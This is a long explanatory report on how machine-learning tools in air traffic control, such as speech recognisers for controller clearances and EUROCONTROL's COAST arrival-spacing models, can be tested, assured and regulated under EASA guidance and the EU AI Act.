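*error-free test commands needed ≈ 3 ÷ claimed error rate*

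| Claimed error rate | Error-free commands needed | Time at Vienna's 456 commands an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 40 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6.6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 66 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6,600 hours |

A well-funded project could manage the first three rows, but covering all 60 combinations in the earlier example at one in 1,000 would take 180,000 commands.

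Passing is harder than it looks from the table, because a recogniser with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the claimed rate, would still make at least one error in 3,000 commands 78% of the time. After one error, the developer needs about 4,700 commands in total to support the same claim, and after two, about 6,300. The developer has to choose the length of the test in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually pass by luck.

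*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses a more cautious formula that also works for models that make errors. Pai works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center.

*samples needed = ln(2 ÷ accepted chance of being wrong) ÷ (2 × margin²)*

Vienna's command error rate was 2.4%, a tenth of a percentage point below the 2.5% limit. Measuring the rate to within that tenth with 95% confidence requires 1.8 million independent commands according to the formula. A normal approximation, which Pai accepts where its assumptions hold, reduces this to about 90,000, but the trial had only about 12,600 commands.

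All of these figures assume independent samples, but one controller's calls are not independent because they share a voice, a microphone and a set of habits. Statisticians correct for this roughly by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of commands per speaker and *r* is how strongly errors cluster by speaker. With 3,000 commands from twelve speakers and an assumed *r* of just 0.01, the test is equivalent to about 860 independent commands and supports a claim of roughly one in 290 instead of one in 1,000. Word error rates differed widely between Vienna's controllers, so errors certainly cluster by speaker to some extent.

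When a flaw affects only certain voices, the number of speakers tested matters more than the number of commands. If the flaw appears for none of twelve tested controllers, testers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 22% of controllers.

Changing traffic weakens the claim over time. Suppose a recogniser gets 0.1% of commands wrong for familiar callsigns and 5% for new ones. If a new airline brings 4% of the traffic, the overall error rate triples to 0.3%, although the software is the same. Pai says of models in general that an error rate stays constant only as long as the mix of inputs does. A provider would need to state how long the evidence remains valid, and check again after each chart or timetable change.

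Researchers have tried to avoid the need for large tests by calculating how much worse a model could perform on new inputs than on its training data. In EASA's MLEAP study, these calculations gave precise limits for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep networks, the kind speech recognisers use.

### Robustness tests, proofs and unfamiliar inputs

Robustness tests change an input slightly and check whether the output stays right. They help show how close the recogniser is to failing, which an average error rate doesn't. A tester can take one clearance and add more and more radio hiss, speed it up by 5% or 10%, or cut off its first syllable. The results show where performance starts to drop and which words the recogniser gets wrong first, but only for the changes the tester thought of. At some noise level nobody can tell "five" from "nine", and from there on the recogniser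 should output a blank.

Testers can also use software to search for failures. Agogino and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program varies the conditions in a simulation until the system being tested fails. For speech, it might find that a certain accent, a weak signal and two similar callsigns together produce a wrong label. Because the program deliberately searches for failures, the share of its trials that fail can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail in service.

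Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range. It works best for small networks, such as the drone collision avoidance system used as an example in EASA's study, which has only a handful of inputs. A three-second call sampled 8,000 times a second has 24,000 inputs. A proof for a recogniser would typically show that, for one particular recording, changing those values by less than a set amount does not alter the output. This could cover faint hiss but not the same words from a slightly slower speaker, because slower speech changes nearly all the values by large amounts. The proof also would not apply to the next recording.

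Proofs are more useful for the parts around the network. For example, software can check whether requirements contradict each other. "Output every command within two seconds" and "output nothing when confidence is low" can't both hold for an unclear call, and discovering this before training saves work. Developers can also prove that a conventional filter never passes on a callsign that is missing from the list.

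The last method is to monitor inputs while the tool is in use. If an input is outside the domain, the monitor blocks the output and the controller enters the command by mouse. Some limits are easy to monitor, because software can measure noise, look up a waypoint on the chart and often detect two voices at once. An unfamiliar accent is harder to detect, because the recogniser may produce a wrong callsign with high confidence.

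The monitor makes mistakes too, so it needs its own test data. Suppose 10 calls in 1,000 fall outside the domain, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also blocks 5% of ordinary calls. It will block nine calls outside the domain and about 50 ordinary ones. That may be acceptable for label filling, since each blocked call means a few extra clicks for the controller.

### Objections from NASA's researchers and the FAA

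None of these methods establishes how good the recogniser has to be. Pai found that the available guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirement from a safety objective, and worked through an example of how this might be done. In the example, a system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "no entry" signs, and may miss no more than two signs in 10,000. It takes twelve images of each sign and must detect the sign in at least six. If each image had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000, well within the limit.

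The images are not independent, because a dirty lens or an odd sign spoils all twelve. If every miss affected a whole sequence, the same 10% miss rate would put the system 500 times over its limit. Pai accepts that the independence assumption is false and uses it only to set the requirement. Developers would have to verify the system with real sequences of images.

Even so, the method would be hard to apply to label filling. The figure of two in 10,000 came from the braking system's safety assessment. The equivalent figure for a speech tool depends on how often an unnoticed wrong label contributes to an incident. Nobody has measured that, so although the standard can require developers to meet a limit of 2.5%, it can't show that this limit is safe.

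Agogino and colleagues raise two further problems. They list kinds of evidence but do not specify how much of each is enough for a given level of risk. They also found no ready way to trace requirements to a model that interprets raw data such as images, and the same difficulty applies to sound. Researchers are trying to link patterns inside neural networks to concepts in the requirements. For speech, this might mean finding the internal values that respond to the word "descend".

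The drafting group has taken a cautious approach, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation. The cap at AL3 keeps trained models out of the most dangerous functions, and developers must produce more evidence the more harm a failure could do. This approach is reasonable for a first issue, but it makes the severity rating even more important, and the rating for speech tools rests on one workshop's judgement.

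According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects instead that the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It would rather have developers set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and the completeness of its data, and then prove that the model meets them.

The FAA is right that good records do not guarantee a good speech recogniser. A developer could document every step and still produce one that leaves out the word "eight". But a test of the finished model is reliable only if its recordings are representative. If the developer took the training and test sets from the same few airlines, the recogniser could pass easily and then fail on flights from an airline missing from both, such as Aegean. Only the data-collection records would reveal the omission. The draft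 also requires performance tests, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

Delay may be the more practical objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doubted whether the standard would be ready in time to support its own rules on AI. Developers don't have to wait for it, because EASA's guidance papers already set out much the same steps. EUROCONTROL has taken a machine-learning tool for spacing arrivals through a similar process.

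## EUROCONTROL's learned tool for spacing arrivals

COAST (Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool) helps set the gaps between landing aircraft. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates Europe's air traffic, trains COAST's models on an airport's weather and flight records. The airport's air traffic control provider can then build the models into the software that shows controllers how closely each aircraft may follow the one ahead. The main aim is to land more aircraft without adding risk, so COAST can be worth using even if it catches no human errors.

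*A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers could show that the models add no risk. One member of the team works for EUROCONTROL, so this is a developer's account, not an outside review.

### Why the gap changes during an approach

An aircraft leaves spinning air behind it that can destabilize the next one, so controllers keep a minimum distance between arrivals, which depends on the two aircraft types. Flying this distance takes longer in a headwind. In an example from *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation* (Llobet Lopez, 2021), 5 nautical miles take 122 seconds in light wind and 141 seconds in a strong headwind. If every pair of arrivals were spaced this way, the strong headwind would reduce landings from about 30 an hour to about 26. Time-based separation avoids most of this loss by keeping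 the time between arrivals roughly constant and reducing the distance in a headwind.

The gap also closes because the leading aircraft slows down first. In another of Llobet Lopez's examples, an Airbus A340 slows from 160 to 135 knots while the A319 behind it is still flying at 160. If that difference lasts two minutes, the A319 gains 0.8 nautical miles.

Controllers have traditionally allowed for this from experience. *Evaluation of feasible machine learning techniques*, an early paper on predicting these flight times, warned that experience would not be enough once the minimum varied with each pair of aircraft types. The scheme Cappellazzo describes in *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions* covers 103 types, which makes more than 10,000 possible pairs.

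### Two markers on the screen

The software draws two markers behind each arriving aircraft. The red one shows the final target distance, which is the closest the follower may be when the leader reaches the runway. The black one is further back and shows the initial target distance, which is how far back the follower should be before the leader slows down. Controllers may let an aircraft pass the black marker as long as they can still keep it behind the red one.

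To place the markers, the software needs a prediction of how long the follower will take to fly the last few miles. COAST makes this prediction with a set of simple regression models, one for each of several distances from the runway. Other models, made of many small decision trees, then add a buffer for the uncertainty in the prediction.

### From a wake rule to a limit on model error

EUROCONTROL's safety case aims for landings that are as safe as before. For wake turbulence, its developers start with recorded approaches in light wind and calculate how much time the old minimum distance gave each aircraft type. The times vary because pilots fly at different speeds, so the developers use three reference times, which are the median, the time that 10% fall below, and the time that 1% fall below. An EASA concept paper on machine learning, which uses COAST as a worked example, gives the resulting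 requirement that in any wind, no more than 50%, 10% and 1% of aircraft pairs may fall below the respective reference times.

Each limit sets the size of a buffer:

*chance that (predicted distance + buffer) is less than the distance needed ≤ allowed error rate*

If the allowed error rate is 2%, the buffer model is meant to produce a buffer that is large enough in 98% of cases. Developers could make the buffer larger to be safer, but then the runway would handle fewer aircraft.

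This approach avoids the difficulty Pai found in deriving a model's performance requirement from a safety objective, because the limit comes from existing practice and not from an accident rate. But it has two weaknesses. "As safe as before" means as safe as in light wind, so pairs in a strong headwind lose most of the extra time that the old rule happened to give them. The percentages also limit how often a gap is too short but not how short it can be, so the worst 1% of pairs could be one second below the reference time or twenty.

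### One pair of aircraft in a strong headwind

In Llobet Lopez's example, the following aircraft takes 141 seconds to fly 5 nautical miles, so its ground speed is about 128 knots. The 122-second reference time in the table comes from her example, but the other two reference times and all the buffers are invented.

| Share of pairs allowed below the reference time | Reference time | Distance flown in that time | Buffer | Total |
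|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 122 s | 4.3 NM | 0.0 NM | 4.3 NM |
| 10% | 115 s | 4.1 NM | 0.3 NM | 4.4 NM |
| 1% | 110 s | 3.9 NM | 0.6 NM | 4.5 NM |

The software uses the largest total, 4.5 nautical miles, because only that distance meets all three limits. If the result exceeded the old 5-mile minimum, the software would use 5 miles. It also checks that the gap meets the minimum radar separation and gives the leading aircraft time to leave the runway.

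The red marker therefore appears 4.5 miles behind the leader. An average follower covers that distance in 127 seconds, 14 seconds less than under the old rule. The follower gains 0.8 miles as the leader slows, so the black marker would be at least 5.3 miles back, plus a buffer for uncertainty about how the leader will slow.

For this case, Llobet Lopez's slide equates 4.6 miles with 122 seconds, although an aircraft at 128 knots flies only 4.3 miles in that time. A buffer could account for the difference, but the slide includes no explanation.

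### Rare aircraft and unusual conditions

A model can meet its limits on average but exceed them for a rare aircraft type. De Petris and colleagues therefore test it separately for each aircraft type, airline, runway and wind band, using flights not used in training. A group passes if its error rate is within the limit and the statistical uncertainty is small enough. The software uses the learned models only for pairs that pass every check.

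For the other pairs, the tool uses cautious estimates based on the aircraft type's average speed in similar wind, with a large buffer. If there are too few flights to calculate an average, it uses the worst behaviour seen in that wake category. A new aircraft type therefore gets a longer gap, up to the old minimum, until the airport has recorded enough landings.

The checks allow a small tolerance above the limit. If 10 of 1,000 test landings fall below the 1% reference time, the measured rate is exactly 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%. This group would fail if there were no tolerance, but a generous tolerance could allow a group that is really over the limit to pass.

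A more serious problem is that most characteristics are checked separately, which can hide a high error rate for a combination of them. Suppose an airline makes 1,000 landings, 50 of them with an unusual aircraft type, and five of those 50 are too close. If only four of its other landings are too close, the airline's error rate is 0.9%. If other airlines make 2,000 landings with the same type and 12 are too close, the rate for the type is 0.8%. Both rates are under 1%, yet one in ten of the airline's landings with that type is too close. De Petris and colleagues acknowledge that treating the characteristics as independent is usually unrealistic. Checking combinations would help but leave fewer flights in each group.

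### What developers check before use

With help from local experts, developers first define the permitted range for each source of data (radar tracks, flight details and weather) and discard outliers. As with overlapping calls in speech data, this cleaning can remove cases that matter. An unusually fast final approach might be a radar error or a real flight of the kind that makes a gap too short.

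De Petris and colleagues recommend dividing the records into four independent sets, one each for training the predictions, training the buffers, checking coverage and running the final test. COAST uses three, and trains the predictions and buffers on the same flights. If the prediction model fits those flights too closely, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on new flights, and the buffers will be too small. The coverage check should detect this, but COAST will then use the cautious estimates for more pairs.

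In the final test, developers replay local landings and calculate how much time each follower would have had if it had been exactly at the marker. They then check the three limits overall and for different wake categories, winds and common aircraft types. The calculation assumes that pilots and controllers would have acted the same way with a shorter gap.

They then create artificial cases, including extreme wind and combinations that the airport has never recorded, and compare the results with those of a simple physical model. They also change the training data slightly to see whether the predictions stay stable. It is less clear how closely the two models must agree, because the requirement in EASA's paper still contains the note "the real criteria should be defined here".

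The framework by De Petris and colleagues does not cover building the models into a working system or monitoring them once controllers use them. If an airline changed how its pilots slow their aircraft, somebody would have to notice that the old error rates no longer applied.

### Where controllers use it and who approves it

According to the ATM Master Plan, Heathrow was the only European airport using time-based separation in 2021, and seven others expected to have it by the end of 2023. Deployment was no longer a legal requirement. Cappellazzo later listed only three airports using it: Heathrow, Gatwick and Amsterdam. Copenhagen and Istanbul were still listed as interested or planning. SESAR reports that Heathrow, Amsterdam and Toronto use a product called Intelligent Approach.

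An airport can use time-based separation without COAST's learned models, so these lists don't show that any listed airport uses COAST. The published evidence for the framework comes from tests of three applications, including COAST, on data from three unnamed major European airports. De Petris and colleagues estimate a possible gain of up to 5% more landings at peak times in light wind, and a larger gain in strong wind.

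EASA's concept paper is guidance and records no approval of COAST. An approved manufacturer would have to take responsibility for putting the models into its equipment, which would then need a certificate, declaration or statement of compliance. The air traffic control provider would have to carry out a local safety assessment and get approval for the changed system. To help, EUROCONTROL has prepared a generic assessment that proposes the second-lowest of ED-153's four assurance levels. The provider, the company integrating the system and the local authority would still have to agree on that level.

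Each airport also needs its own models, because airlines, runways, winds and aircraft types differ, and the reference times come from local landings. In the EUROCONTROL presentation *AI for the Aviation Network*, Cramet (2024) says that retraining at each airport "remains a constraint". Even a busy airport can have too little data on less common aircraft types. With 300 landings a day, a type that makes up 1% of traffic lands about 1,100 times a year. If developers divide those flights equally among four sets, each has about 270, slightly fewer than the 300 error-free examples needed to support a claim of one error in 100. Splitting them again by wind would leave far fewer.

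### Why speech is harder

| | COAST | Speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Wind, runway, aircraft types and similar facts | About 24,000 sound samples in a three-second call |
| Correct answer | Recorded by radar for every landing | Known only after someone transcribes the call |
| Safer direction for an error | A longer gap | None for a wrong value |
| Fallback | A larger buffer or the old minimum distance | Manual entry |

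An airport with 300 landings a day can collect more than 100,000 outcomes a year from radar without anyone labelling them. But radar records only the time between aircraft, not how close the following aircraft came to a dangerous wake, so COAST's developers still have to assume that the old gaps were safe enough.

COAST's biggest advantage may be that one direction of error, too much spacing, is safer than the other. If its developers are unsure, they can add half a mile. A speech recogniser that hears flight level 120 when the controller said 110 can't be made safer by adding a margin. It can leave the field blank, which works for label filling, but a readback detector that raises no alert may miss a real error.

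However, controllers can catch a speech tool's mistakes more easily, because they know what they said. They can't easily tell whether a marker should be at 4.2 or 4.5 miles. According to EASA's paper, controllers are not normally trained to calculate the initial target distance and must rely on the software for it. COAST's safety case therefore depends much more on the models being right than a speech tool's does.

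Spacing tools could eventually use speech too. According to CORDIS, the European project ORCI is developing an arrival-spacing aid trained on surveillance data and on information from conversations between controllers and pilots. The work is at an early research stage. Such a tool would need evidence about how speech recognition errors affect the spacing it recommends.

### Using a digital twin to produce test evidence

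Recorded traffic contains few dangerous or unusual situations, so developers need another way to test how their tools handle them. One option is a digital twin, a computer model of a real system that uses the system's data to predict what it will do next. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check a twin of the upper airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. The twin belongs to Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, which uses it to train and test AI systems that control simulated traffic.

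A twin's test results are useful only if the twin behaves enough like real traffic. Keane and colleagues divide the claim that it does into four parts and list the evidence each one needs. They compare the stored data with the real world, the replayed flights with the stored data, and the predicted flights with the replayed ones. Finally, they check that AI controllers receive accurate information and that people can assess the controllers' performance. If a flight replays correctly but the twin predicts it badly, the fault must be in the prediction model.

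Keane and colleagues' results for descending Boeing 737-800s show why the intended use matters. The twin generates many possible descents to reflect uncertainty about things like aircraft weight. The distribution of times these took to reach the bottom of the descent would have to shift by about 32 seconds to match the real one. They set no pass mark for this difference. That accuracy might be good enough for planning traffic in upper airspace, but it would be far too imprecise for spacing arrivals, where the whole saving in the earlier example was 14 seconds. The twin also has only a simplified version of the airspace around London's airports, so it couldn't currently test COAST.

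To create rare situations, the team uses a language model to write traffic scenarios, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path. With automatic feedback on its mistakes, GPT-5 met every requirement in tests where no aircraft came into conflict. This is evidence that the model follows instructions, but not that the traffic is realistic. To check realism, Keane and colleagues propose comparing the scenarios with real data and having controllers rate them. The twin does not yet support holding patterns or clearances with conditions attached, and the team excludes emergency flights from its data. They do not yet claim that the twin is accurate enough for its intended use.

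A sufficiently accurate twin could help measure how often an unnoticed wrong label causes trouble, which is the biggest gap in the case for speech tools. Testers could replay real traffic, put wrong levels into the flight data at the rate seen in Vienna, and count the real conflicts that conflict detection then missed. They would still need working controllers in the simulation to find out how many of those conflicts people would notice on their own.

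## The European Union's proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation

The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024, but very little of it applies directly to air traffic control tools. The European Commission must consider the Act's requirements when it makes rules under aviation's own safety laws. EASA is drafting those rules and published the first part, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025.

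EASA's approach includes learning assurance, as the draft industry standard does. Unlike that standard, it also covers human factors, such as whether controllers can understand a tool, catch its mistakes and work without it.

### How the AI Act reaches a control room

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components of products that certain other European laws cover. An annex lists those laws in two sections. Makers of products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, must meet the Act's own requirements. Section B is for sectors with their own approval systems, including aviation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, mainly the one that defines high-risk products and a block that mostly amends other laws.

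The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expects many AI systems inside certified aircraft to count as high-risk. Whether ground equipment would count is less clear, because the aviation entry in Section B concerns the design and production of aircraft, chiefly drones, and doesn't mention air traffic control.

Article 108 of the Act largely avoids that problem. It amends the Basic Regulation, Europe's main aviation safety law. The amendment requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under certain articles of that law about AI systems that are safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* lists the original six articles, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven more from the July amendments.

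| Aviation domain | Articles of the Basic Regulation | In the list since |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | 17, 19 | 2024 |
| Air traffic management | 43, 47 | 2024 |
| Unmanned aircraft | 57, 58 | 2024 |
| Aircrew | 27 | 2026 |
| Air operations | 31, 32 | 2026 |
| Aerodromes | 36, 39 | 2026 |
| Air traffic controllers | 50, 53 | 2026 |

Rules on air traffic equipment were therefore covered from the start, and rules on controllers' licences and training were added this year. The phrase "take into account" allows the Commission to adapt the requirements. According to the July regulation's preamble, it must do so without interfering with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures.

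The AI Act does not require air traffic control tools to have an EU declaration of conformity or CE marking, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets European requirements. iFactory's *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation* states that all high-risk aviation AI will need both from 2027, which is wrong for these tools. Articles 47 and 48, which cover the declaration and the mark, are not among the articles that apply to Section B products. Article 108 doesn't bring them in either, since it refers only to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter and they are in Section 5. A speech tool would still need the certificate, declaration or statement that the ground equipment rules require. The computer it runs on may carry a CE mark for other reasons, such as electrical safety.

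The vendor's dates are wrong too. The July regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028, and those for separately listed uses, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission, not manufacturers. Developers of a speech tool will have new duties only when the aviation rules change.

### Which tools are safety components

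The July regulation also redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, automation or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A readback detector meets the definition because its purpose is to catch dangerous errors. Label filling is harder to classify because the manufacturer determines the intended purpose and could describe the tool as a way to save typing. Whether the tool meets the definition would then depend on what happens when it fails, which is the weakest part of the 2023 safety assessment. A manufacturer could cite the assessment's rating of "no immediate effect on safety" to argue that Article 108 doesn't cover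 the tool.

The same argument would be hard to make for callsign highlighting, because the Madrid trial's researchers warned that a wrong highlight might lead to an accident.

### What EASA has proposed so far

The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the proposal's full title, which lists detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Detailed specifications are technical standards that EASA issues itself. Acceptable means of compliance describe one way to meet a requirement, and a company may propose another.

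The proposal is generic, so the same text would apply to a cockpit, an airport or a control room. EASA wants it to support the use of AI in the domains named in Article 108 and to be extendable to others. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and other techniques will follow. The first issue of ED-324 is narrower, covering only models trained on labelled examples. EASA's proposal may still leave out the newest readback detectors, because the agency's 2024 concept paper put large language models in a "hybrid" category that it had not yet addressed.

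The proposal is not yet binding. EASA split the work into four subtasks: a general framework, its means of compliance, changes to the rules for the domains in Article 108, and changes for other domains. NPA 2025-07 belongs to the first half of that work. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to build the framework into the rules for each domain, which for air traffic control include the regulations on service providers, ground equipment and controller licensing.

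EASA (2026) described its recent AI work in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors. The paper doesn't mention a second proposal, so the proposal had probably not appeared by then.

Until the rules change, developers can use EASA's concept papers, which set out objectives for AI systems and examples of how to meet them. The papers are guidance, but EASA reports that it already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which applicants must meet. The rulemaking is based on the second paper, from March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed third paper in June, which adds systems with more autonomy and techniques such as reinforcement learning, and took comments on it until 12 August.

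The two air traffic examples in the 2024 paper are a tool that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend, and the approach spacing tool COAST. Neither is a speech tool. The closest match is an aid that suggests a radio frequency to a pilot.

### AI levels and three speech tools

EASA grades AI by how work is divided between software and people. Level 0 is automation with no link to decisions, and level 3 is software that works with little or no human intervention. Levels 1 and 2 matter most for controllers' tools, and the concept papers split each into two sublevels.

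| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Decides and acts |
| 1B, assistance | Also helps with the choice, for instance by proposing an option | Decides and acts |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides or acts automatically on tasks fixed in advance | Directs the work, and can check and override each step |
| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal and can negotiate or take over tasks as the situation changes | Supervises, and shares some authority with the software |

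A tool that identifies which pilot is speaking and highlights that flight on the screen is at level 1A. The controller decides what to do about it.

A tool that proposes a label entry and waits for a click is probably at level 1B, because the controller has to choose between accepting, correcting and rejecting the value, and the proposal influences that choice. One could argue for 1A, because the controller made the real decision when giving the clearance. In either case, nothing enters the flight data until the controller acts.

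The Vienna design belongs at level 2 because the software enters the value by itself after ten seconds unless the controller objects. 2A fits better than 2B because the tasks are fixed in advance and the tool does not negotiate. Frankfurt's tool, which acts at once and offers an undo button for some commands, is at the same level.

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues put speech recognition at level 2A in their 2023 safety assessment, before EASA had finished the 2024 paper. Level 2A is right for label filling with a timer, but too high for the other three uses they assessed, which only provide information by highlighting flights or listing commands in a separate window.

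Even for the Vienna tool, level 2A assumes more control than the controllers seem to have had. They gave 456 label commands an hour, or one every eight seconds, and a timer held each value for up to ten seconds. If a controller left every value to the timer, an average of 1.3 timers would be running at any moment. The controller could in principle override each value, but would also be talking, listening and watching the traffic.

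A tool's level doesn't show how much harm its errors could cause. For example, a wrong highlight could do more harm than a wrong label, even though the highlighting tool is two steps lower on the scale.

EASA therefore uses a second scale, the assurance level, to determine how much evidence the developer must produce. The AI level largely determines which objectives apply. For level 1A, the 2024 paper relies mostly on existing rules for designing displays, while explanations become important at 1B and task sharing at level 2. A callsign highlighter could have few human-factors objectives but need strong evidence that it rarely highlights the wrong flight.

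This gives developers of label-filling tools an incentive to replace the timer with a compulsory click, which could move the tool from 2A to 1B and let them avoid the objectives on sharing tasks. If controllers then clicked without reading, about as many wrong values would reach the flight data as before.

### Explanations in operation

The human-factors chapter of the 2024 paper first covers explanations. EASA wants them to be clear, suited to the task and the user's expertise, and given while the user can still act on them. Users should be able to ask for more detail, and the system should indicate how reliable its output is.

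In the ten seconds before a speech tool's value is accepted, the controller needs to know which words the recogniser detected, and an explanation of the neural network's inner workings would be useless. As with a readback alert, a button to replay the audio would help more than the transcript alone.

The display could indicate reliability by marking doubtful values, but it would not mark errors to which the recogniser assigned high confidence. A developer should therefore report how many of the tool's errors, and how many correct values, the display marks as doubtful.

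### Sharing tasks and talking to the machine

The level 2 objectives cover how the controller and the software divide tasks and whether they work from the same picture of the situation. Some apply mainly to collaboration; for example, the software should be able to suggest a better solution, give reasons for it and accept a new division of tasks. A label-filling tool doesn't need most of these abilities, but the controller does need to know which entries the tool is handling. If two calls overlap and the tool leaves the label unchanged, it should show that it has not made the entry, or the controller may assume the entry is coming.

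Other objectives deal with spoken interaction. The system should acknowledge the user's requests, detect possible misunderstandings and help resolve them, without disturbing the user's other conversations. EASA evidently had in mind a person speaking to the machine, as controllers in the Oslo trial did when they operated their displays by voice.

The Vienna tool only monitors the controller's speech to a pilot. It acknowledges that speech by displaying a purple value in the label, but the controller may not be looking there when the value appears. The controller would reliably hear a spoken reply, but it would compete with the pilot's readback, which the controller is legally required to check. A silent display therefore seems better for routine entries, perhaps with a sound for the few that could be dangerous.

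### Human errors and system failures

The 2024 paper treats user mistakes separately from system failures. The design should make user mistakes less likely, tolerate those that still happen and help the user notice them. A tool that fills in labels helps with forgotten entries but handles slips of the tongue badly, because it copies them into the label. To meet the objective, a developer could have the tool compare the spoken level with the flight's plan or nearby traffic and ask the controller to confirm an unlikely value.

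When a system fails, the software should diagnose the problem, notify the user and support the recovery. Loss of the callsign list is a good test, because the tool makes far more errors without it while every screen looks normal. Conventional software can easily detect that the list has stopped arriving, then switch off automatic entry and display the reason. A list that lacks one diverted flight is a harder case, because nothing has visibly failed. The tool could at least avoid matching an unfamiliar callsign to the most similar flight on the list.

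### Training and the loss of skill

EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals about eight imagined uses of AI. The average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. One of their worries was that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over their tasks.

Under the concept papers, developers should identify the new skills users will need and the old ones they may lose, and address both through training. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller shows that the agency matches these objectives to the AI Act's articles on risk management and human oversight. His slides also move over-reliance from the ethics objectives to human factors, where a trial can measure it.

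The Vienna tool almost eliminated manual entry, so that is the skill most obviously at risk from label filling. After a year with such a tool, a controller would have had very little practice. If the tool then failed during heavy traffic, the controller would have to return to full manual entry. A provider could schedule regular sessions without the tool and measure whether controllers still enter clearances as quickly and completely as before.

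Controllers stay practised at checking by encountering errors. Training could include sessions with planted errors, so that controllers learn which values the recogniser tends to get wrong. Instructors could use mistakes the recogniser has made at the local site, such as confusing one waypoint with another or often missing a particular airline.

### Whether a click counts as oversight

Aviation rules must take into account the AI Act's article on human oversight, among other requirements. Under that article, the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. In its September paper, EASA warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

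By that standard, even a complete log of confirmations is poor evidence of oversight, because a click shows only that the controller clicked, and a timer running out shows even less. A trial with planted errors would provide better evidence, but it needs a pass mark.

One option is to require that the tool leave no more wrong entries than the mouse does. In Vienna, the recogniser got about 11 label commands an hour wrong. Controllers using only the mouse left about 4.6 wrong or unspoken values an hour in the labels. The two counts are not quite the same thing, but they give a rough threshold:

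*share of errors controllers must stop = (11 − 4.6) ÷ 11 ≈ 58%*

In the trial they corrected about half of the tool's failures, so oversight by timer would probably have fallen slightly short of this level. The tool still left far fewer values missing, and an authority might reasonably weigh that benefit against a few more wrong values.

A trial of compulsory confirmation could be small. If controllers stopped 70 of 100 wrong values, the true share would plausibly be between 60% and 78%, a range just above the threshold. At 11 errors an hour, collecting 100 would take about nine hours. The range would be wider in practice because some controllers check more carefully than others, so the researchers would need many controllers with a few errors each. To show that controllers stop 99% of errors, they would have to stop 299 in a row, which would take about 27 hours.

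The trial should also cover the situations in which checking is most likely to fail, including heavy traffic, an emergency, the loss of the callsign list and a controller who has used the tool for months. Eye tracking could show whether controllers looked at a value before clicking. The trial would also have to test what happens when the tool is suddenly switched off.

If a better recogniser brought the tool's error rate down to the 0.3% that the Vienna extractor achieved on perfect transcripts, the tool would make about 1.4 errors an hour. Even if controllers caught none of them, it would leave fewer wrong values than mouse entry does. The tool could then fail a rule that requires effective oversight but pass one that requires fewer wrong entries.

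The number of wrong entries is the better test for label filling, if the errors are no more dangerous than those controllers make. An authority should ask for both tests for callsign highlighting, because one unnoticed error can misdirect an aircraft.

Under EASA's paper, an AI tool that an approved organisation uses in its own work may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without that check. The same distinction is useful for tools that make entries from a controller's speech. A controller who confirms such an entry from memory, between two other calls, does not verify it fully and independently. Comparing the entry with the level selected on the aircraft's autopilot comes much closer.

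### Objections from pilots, controllers and industry

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on NPA 2025-07, which closed in February 2026. EASA usually publishes comments and its replies around the time it adopts a final text, so most reactions known so far come from the trade press and from statements made for other purposes.

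The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Applied strictly, that would rule out much of level 2. Whether it would rule out the Vienna timer depends on what counts as a decision. The controller has already chosen the flight level and the software only records it, but after ten seconds the software also accepts the record as correct, which is itself a decision.

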